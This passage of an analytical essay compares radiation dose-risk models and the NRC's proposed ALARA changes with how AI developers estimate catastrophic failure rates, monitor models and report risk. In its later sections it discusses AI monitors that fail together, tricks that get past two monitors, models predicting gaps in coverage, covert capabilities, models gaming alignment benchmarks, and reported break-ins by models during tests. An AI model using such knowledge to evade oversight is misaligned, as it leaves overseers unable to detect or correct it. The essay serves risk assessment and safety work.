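Studies of people can't measure the risk at much lower doses, because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's civilian reactors, compares the problem to a faint signal in loud noise. Pappas reports the commission's estimate that 1 mSv a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Over 70 years, that is 0.005 percentage points per millisievert.

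Suppose researchers compare an exposed group with an equally large unexposed one and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a dose of 100 mSv, they need about 100,000 people in each group. At 10 mSv they need 10 million, and at 1 mSv a billion. Even then, a slight difference in smoking between the groups could produce the same result.

### A line, a threshold or a benefit

The main argument for the straight line below 100 mSv is biological. A single track of radiation can break both strands of a cell's DNA, and the cell may repair the break wrongly. A lower dose hits fewer cells, but each hit does the same damage. The NRC's staff argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses or a single track were harmless. The body can also kill damaged cells, but tumors get past that defense, and the staff saw no reason to expect it to work better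 against tumors caused by radiation.

Supporters of a threshold reply that cells respond differently at low doses. Slow damage leaves more time for repair, and in some experiments a small dose makes cells better at withstanding a larger one. France's Academy of Sciences concluded in 2005 that the linear model could greatly overestimate risks at low doses. Even ICRP halves the slope at low doses to allow for the weaker effect of small or slow doses.

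They also point to places with high natural radiation, such as part of the coast of Kerala in India. Nair and colleagues followed about 70,000 people there and reported in 2009 that cancer did not increase with dose. They estimated a 13% decrease per gray, with a 95% interval from a 58% decrease to a 46% increase. This result fits a threshold, but the interval overlaps the one from INWORKS, so the two studies don't clearly conflict.

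A bolder claim is *hormesis*, the idea that low doses of radiation are good for people because they stimulate the body's defenses. In 2015, three petitions based largely on this idea asked the NRC to abandon the linear model. Their requests included doubling the limit for workers to 100 mSv a year and applying the same limit to the public. The NRC denied the petitions in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021). It found no compelling evidence for using hormesis in radiation protection and noted that none of the authoritative advisory bodies supported doing so.

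The denial was justified. Studies too small to detect a slight harm can't detect a slight benefit either. Groups of workers can also look healthier than the public because sick people are less likely to hold such jobs.

The evidence for added risk is strong above 100 mSv and moderately good for total doses in the tens of millisieverts. For a single millisievert, there is only the biological argument. A threshold might exist, but according to a 2020 analysis that the NRC cites, it would be no higher than about 10 mSv, well below the 50 mSv that US workers are allowed to receive in a year.

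### What each mistake would cost

If the linear model overstates the risk from radiation, power companies spend money on unnecessary shielding and procedures, and some reactors may never get built. The greatest harm may come after accidents. Authorities in Fukushima have attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships that followed the 2011 disaster, many of them among old people who had to leave hospitals and care homes. The earthquake and tsunami contributed to some of those deaths, so not all of them resulted from fear of radiation.

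If the model understates the risk, or if regulators wrongly relax it, people will get cancers that nobody can trace to their cause. Richardson told Pappas that, under the linear model, a worker who received the full 50 mSv every year of a career would have a lifetime cancer risk about 20 percentage points higher. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration considers one death per 1,000 workers a significant risk. Few workers come near 50 mSv a year, partly because of a rule that the US government now proposes to remove.

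### The US reconsideration

That rule requires operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable," or ALARA, even when doses are already below the legal limits. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model, which he criticized in the order as lacking a "sound scientific basis," according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). He also told the commission to consider fixed limits below which no further precautions would apply.

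In July 2026, the NRC proposed to keep the linear model because it found no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative." It also rejected a system based only on fixed limits, since there is no scientific consensus on a threshold dose for cancer. But it proposed to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). It argued that operators and inspectors had lost sight of the word "reasonably," and that reducing very small doses further may do society more harm than the radiation.

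Under the new system, the limit for the public would stay at 1 mSv a year above background. Operators would not have to reduce doses below 0.25 mSv, and for doses between 0.25 and 1 mSv they could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to reduce them. For radioactive wastewater, the current objective is 0.03 mSv a year, so the level that requires action would rise about eightfold.

Ho Nieh, the commission's chairman, told reporters that the exposure standards "are not changing" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). That is true of the general limits, but the proposal would also let operators apply for higher public limits case by case, and let workers exceed some annual limits if their average over several years stays low enough.

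Experts disagree about the result. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, told Pappas that in practice people had driven doses as low as possible, whether or not that was reasonable. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, pointed out that current public doses are well below 0.25 mSv and doubted that they would stay there without pressure from regulators. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the commission of giving in to political pressure even as it confirmed the science behind the linear model. McGuire writes that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, supports keeping the model but has concerns about other parts of the rule.

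The commission's own numbers don't suggest that ALARA has held back nuclear power much. The commission expects the whole rule to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, while a single plant can cost more than $30 billion. The savings estimate leaves out benefits the commission could not quantify, such as faster design of new reactors.

The rule isn't final. Public comments closed on August 31, 2026, and the commission planned to publish the final version on February 17, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In February 2026, it was aiming for November (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026). The Department of Energy, which has its own radiation rules, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

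In the 1983 report's terms, the NRC has kept its scientific assumption and changed its policy. Someone can accept the straight line and still think that a risk of a few in a million isn't worth spending money on. But the commission also suggests that the risk at these doses may be zero. That part of the proposal is harder to follow, because it is a claim about the curve, and the commission says it has no better curve than the straight line.

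### Multiplying tiny doses by huge populations

The linear model makes it easy to convert a tiny dose into a number of deaths. A flight across the United States gives each passenger about 0.035 mSv. At 0.005 percentage points per millisievert, that adds about 1.75 in a million to each passenger's risk of dying of cancer, or about 175 deaths if 100 million passengers take one flight each.

In its 2007 recommendations, ICRP warned against this calculation. It considers the *collective dose*, the sum of everyone's doses, useful for comparing ways to protect people. But it says forecasters should not use it to predict cancer deaths when each person's dose is trivial, because the result hides large biological and statistical uncertainties. In the flight example, about 20 million of the 100 million passengers would die of solid cancers anyway, and that number varies by about 4,000 by chance. No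 study could detect 175 extra deaths against that variation, and there may be none if radiation is harmless below some threshold dose.

This problem affected forecasts of eventual deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Estimates ranged from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to tens of thousands across Europe, partly because forecasters disagreed about whether to include the millions of people who received very small doses. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation declined to project a number of deaths for those people.

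Multiplying a small failure rate by billions of AI episodes may or may not be the same mistake, depending on where the rate came from. ICRP objects to the equivalent radiation calculation because nobody has verified the risk per dose at such low doses, not because the risk is small.

Suppose a developer randomly samples five million episodes from a model's ordinary use, and experts confirm 50 failures among them. The failure rate is one in 100,000, so the next 100 million episodes should contain about 1,000 failures, with a 95% interval of roughly 740 to 1,320 if the episodes are independent. The developer needs no curve for this forecast because it measured the rate under the same conditions it is forecasting. ICRP's warning therefore doesn't apply, but the forecast could still be wrong if use changes or the experts missed some failures.

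Suppose another developer has no data from use. It puts the model under strong pressure, sees failures in 10% of episodes, and assumes that ordinary use applies one ten-thousandth as much pressure. A straight line then gives a rate of one in 100,000, so this developer also predicts 1,000 failures in 100 million episodes. But the other curves compared earlier would give anything from 0.1 to 100,000 failures. This forecast has the same weakness as the figure of 175 deaths among air passengers, and the developer should say that it depends on one assumed curve.

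Many real forecasts fall between these two cases. When OpenAI replayed old conversations with a new model, it measured failure rates on real prompts but had to assume that the simulation behaved like the live service. For calculator hacking, that assumption contributed to a 21-fold error. The warning applies to the unverified part of such a forecast, and comparing simulated with real failure rates is one way to verify that part.

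ICRP's exception for comparisons also applies here. A developer that tests two safeguards under the same strong pressure can use the results to choose between them without knowing how many failures either would allow in use. This works if failures decline in the same way with both safeguards as the pressure falls. Repeating the test under milder pressure would show whether the ranking holds at least down to that level.

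## Turning failure rates into release decisions

Whether a company should release a model depends on both the model's failure rate and how many failures are tolerable. For bad medical advice, the tolerable number might be in the hundreds, but for catastrophes it is close to zero. In that case, it makes sense to start with the number of catastrophes a company could accept and calculate the failure rate its models would need.

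### One in a trillion

Suppose a company wants an average of at most one catastrophic failure in ten years, and people run its models 100 billion times a year. That is a trillion runs in ten years, so the failure rate can be no higher than one in a trillion. Even this is a weak target, because at that rate the chance of at least one catastrophe in the ten years is 63%. Reducing that chance to 10% would require a rate of about one in ten trillion.

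Testing whole episodes can't show that the catastrophe rate is below one in a trillion. By the rule of three, the company would need three trillion runs without a catastrophe to show this with 95% confidence. That is 30 years' worth of use, and at a cent per run it would cost $30 billion.

The way around this is to split the claim into stages:

catastrophe rate = rate of the behavior × chance that nobody catches it × chance that it then causes severe harm.

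If a model attempts something dangerous once in a million episodes, safeguards miss one attempt in 1,000, and one missed attempt in 1,000 ends in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion per episode.

Each of these numbers is large enough to test, at least in principle. If three upper bounds each hold with 95% confidence, they are only guaranteed to hold together with 85% confidence. For 95% overall, each bound needs about 98.3%, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to 4.1. The company would then need 4.1 million episodes without a dangerous attempt and 4,100 staged attempts that the safeguards all catch. Bounding the last factor would take another 4,100 attempts that nobody stops and that all end without catastrophe. No company can run that experiment in the real world, so the estimate of the last factor usually depends on a judgment about what the model can do.

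### When the stages fail together

The formula is exact only if testers measure each chance among the episodes that reach that stage. If they measure the stages separately and multiply the results, the estimate can be far too low.

In a hypothetical deployment, one episode in a million contains a dangerous attempt. Of every 1,000 attempts, 999 are clumsy. The safeguards catch all of those, and none could have caused a catastrophe anyway. The other attempt is skillful, and it always gets past the safeguards and causes a catastrophe. Testers would correctly find that the safeguards miss one attempt in 1,000 and that one attempt in 1,000 can cause a catastrophe. Multiplying both rates by the rate of attempts gives one catastrophe per trillion episodes. The true rate is one per billion, because the attempts that get past the safeguards are the same ones that cause catastrophes. At 100 billion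 episodes a year, that means 100 catastrophes a year instead of the estimated one every ten years.

Adding a second monitor can help less than expected for the same reason. If two monitors each miss 1% of attempts and their misses are independent, both miss one attempt in 10,000. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a trick that gets past both, such as reasoning that presents an attack as an exercise, both miss about one in 200. That is about 50 times the rate you get by multiplying the two miss rates. Nuclear engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor.

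The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its old transcripts had a shared cause of this kind. A faulty setup in hacking tests built by one outside partner left the models online. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards included in released versions, as is standard in such tests. Multiplying the small chances of an open connection, an attack and a failure to notice it, as if they were independent, would have badly underestimated the risk.

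Sometimes a safeguard isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months, until April 2026. If a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests when it is running but is off for 1% of them, about 1.1% get through overall, which is 11 times the rate a test of the filter would show.

### What Anthropic reports

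In the summary of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk in words. It called sabotage by its models and help with known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible," automated research "very low," and help with novel weapons low but with substantial uncertainty. The summary gives no failure rate, no measure of exposure beyond noting heavy use inside the company, and no numerical limit on tolerable risk. On whether the risk is acceptable, it says that Anthropic believes its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test."

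Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. By August, the rating had risen to low.

The August report has more structure, splitting the risk from misalignment into the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated (as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*). This is close to the three-stage formula, but the main claims about the factors are again in words, such as "very unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated." Mowshowitz objects that the split is an accounting identity, true by definition and useful only if someone can measure the parts. He is right that the split proves nothing by itself, but it does make it easier to see which part of the argument is weak.

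One weakness is that many of the parts depend on the same claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. A model with such capabilities could pass the alignment tests and evade the monitors, so the first two factors would both be wrong.

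Anthropic reports that one of its monitors checks a 25% sample of the exchanges in which a common type of coding agent might take an action with serious effects, and that staff review around 50 cases a week by hand. A filtering step cuts false alarms about 185-fold, although Mowshowitz notes that in two cases it also removed most of the real hits.

Anthropic argues, in part, that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, so the company would probably notice at least one attempt. For example, if the monitor has a 25% chance of reading each attempt and recognizes half of those it reads, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is 74%. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some gaps in coverage. If all ten attempts went through one gap, the chance of catching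 any of them would be zero.

The company also sets numerical thresholds for its models' capabilities. For automated research, the early-warning threshold is reached when AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. The contents list of the August report shows that Anthropic had updated this threshold and the one for novel weapons since the previous report. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and would rather they kept to it even then. The 1983 committee called for written guidelines for the same purpose.

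### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, which reviewed parts of both reports, has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticizing the evidence for them. METR (2026) agreed with the February report's section on automated research that the risk was very low, but found that the report didn't adequately show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model couldn't do such research.

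In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

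Of the three stages, Jurkovic and colleagues rely mostly on the last, the model's inability to do severe harm, which is also the most likely to change with the next model. Their agreement is useful evidence about the models Anthropic had in July 2026, but much weaker evidence about later ones.

A numerical threshold at least gives people something specific to disagree about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A label such as "low" is harder to dispute. Mowshowitz, who would be inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium," points out that nobody has strictly defined the difference between the two.

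### OpenAI and the European code

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. According to the summary in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), models train without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached it. For research jobs, a separate mechanism stops the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

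That summary contains no failure rate, exposure or tolerable level. The 35 seconds is a testable standard for how fast a safeguard works. To estimate the chance of harm from it, a company would also need to know how long people take to give the order and how much an agent can do before it stops. OpenAI's system cards do give failure rates, but a rate supports a release decision only if someone has also said what rate would be too high.

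Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's 2026 framework for meeting new laws defines systemic risk by events that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This severity threshold determines what counts as a failure, but not how probable a failure is allowed to be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

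The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to requiring the whole calculation. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory has to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, define in advance how much risk it will accept, add a safety margin and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. For example, the model may gain abilities after the assessment, testers may miss some of its abilities, and users may get around a safeguard.

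But the code sets no numerical failure rate, exposure or tolerable level. The company chooses the acceptance criteria and the size of the margin, and it normally has to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. Risk estimates may be qualitative, so a company can describe a risk as "moderate" without giving a probability.

A more demanding format is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that some structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because each level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to write them as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. Even an incomplete safety case would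 help with the three-stage argument, since critics could examine the evidence for each factor separately.

### An illustrative default

These documents say little about what a company should assume when the evidence runs out. EPA's straight line does that job for chemicals. A comparable default for AI might allow a release only if

m × U × N ≤ T.

Here U is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate in tests, N is the exposure, m is a margin for conditions that nobody tested, and T is the tolerable number of failures. The default assumes U holds across the whole deployment. This rule is an illustration that no regulator or company uses, and the margin of 10 in the examples below is a policy choice.

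For example, a coding agent might delete the wrong files. It deleted none in 30,000 realistic test tasks, so U is one in 10,000. The company expects ten million tasks in the first year and will tolerate 1,000 such deletions, since most users keep backups. With a margin of 10, the default estimate is up to 10,000 deletions, ten times the limit, so the agent fails.

The company could run 300,000 failure-free tests instead of 30,000, or begin with a tenth of the planned use. It could also relax the default if it has evidence about what causes the failures. If engineers show that the agent deletes the wrong files only when it has permission to write outside the project folder, they can check how common that permission is in real use and whether the tests covered it properly. If the tests did, the engineers have a reason to drop the margin, and the figure falls to 1,000.

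Knowing which tasks are dangerous doesn't lower the figure by itself. If 10% of tasks come with this permission, the exposure falls to one million. But only 3,000 of the test tasks had the permission, so the upper bound on the failure rate for those tasks rises to one in 1,000, which cancels out the lower exposure.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 offer a rough check on the margin. In all eight categories listed earlier, the default with a margin of 10 would have covered the real failure rate. It came closest to being too low for calculator hacking, where the simulation found about three cases in 200,000 replies. That gives an upper bound of 3.9 per 100,000 and a default of 39, compared with a real rate of 35.2, so a margin of 9 would have been too small. For help with violent wrongdoing, the default would have been more than 13 times the real rate. These forecasts cover only one release of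 one company's model, so they can't show that 10 is the right margin.

### Objections

If the default is too strict for minor harms, it is better to raise T, the tolerable number of failures, than to loosen the estimate. For example, a tenfold margin on top of an upper bound might hold back a useful model because it asks for confirmation too often. A company can tolerate ten million needless questions a year and still estimate their number cautiously. It can also release the model to a few users first, because early failures of this kind do little harm, and then replace the test rate with one measured in real use.

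The opposite complaint, that the default is too lax when failures are deliberate or arrive together, is harder to answer. In the earlier example, a jailbreak spreads among users until it causes 100 times as many failures, far more than a margin of 10 covers. A larger margin wouldn't solve the problem, because the test results put no upper bound on how far a jailbreak can spread. For attacks, a company would do better to measure how much effort skilled testers need to find a working jailbreak and how quickly the company can block one.

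Failures with a shared cause also need a separate limit. A thousand deletions a year may be tolerable if they are spread out, but not if one faulty update causes them all within an hour at the same hospital. Releasing updates gradually limits how many episodes one mistake can affect. The default works best for common, unintended and recoverable failures. For the catastrophe at the start of this section, it would require 30 trillion clean runs.

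The last objection is that the numbers are falsely precise, and there are good grounds for it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. An estimate of one in a trillion may therefore be only the product of three guesses. If each guess could be off by a factor of ten either way, the product could be off by a factor of about 54 if the errors are unrelated, or 1,000 if all three are wrong in the same direction.

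But Cotra also thinks that companies' current claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and replacing a doubtful number with "low" makes that problem worse. If a company wrote that it expected fewer than one sabotage attempt in a million internal sessions, an outside evaluator could check the claim against the logs. The company could publish that figure even if it didn't know how many attempts its monitors would miss. In that case, it should report the second factor as unknown rather than multiply the three factors into a single probability.
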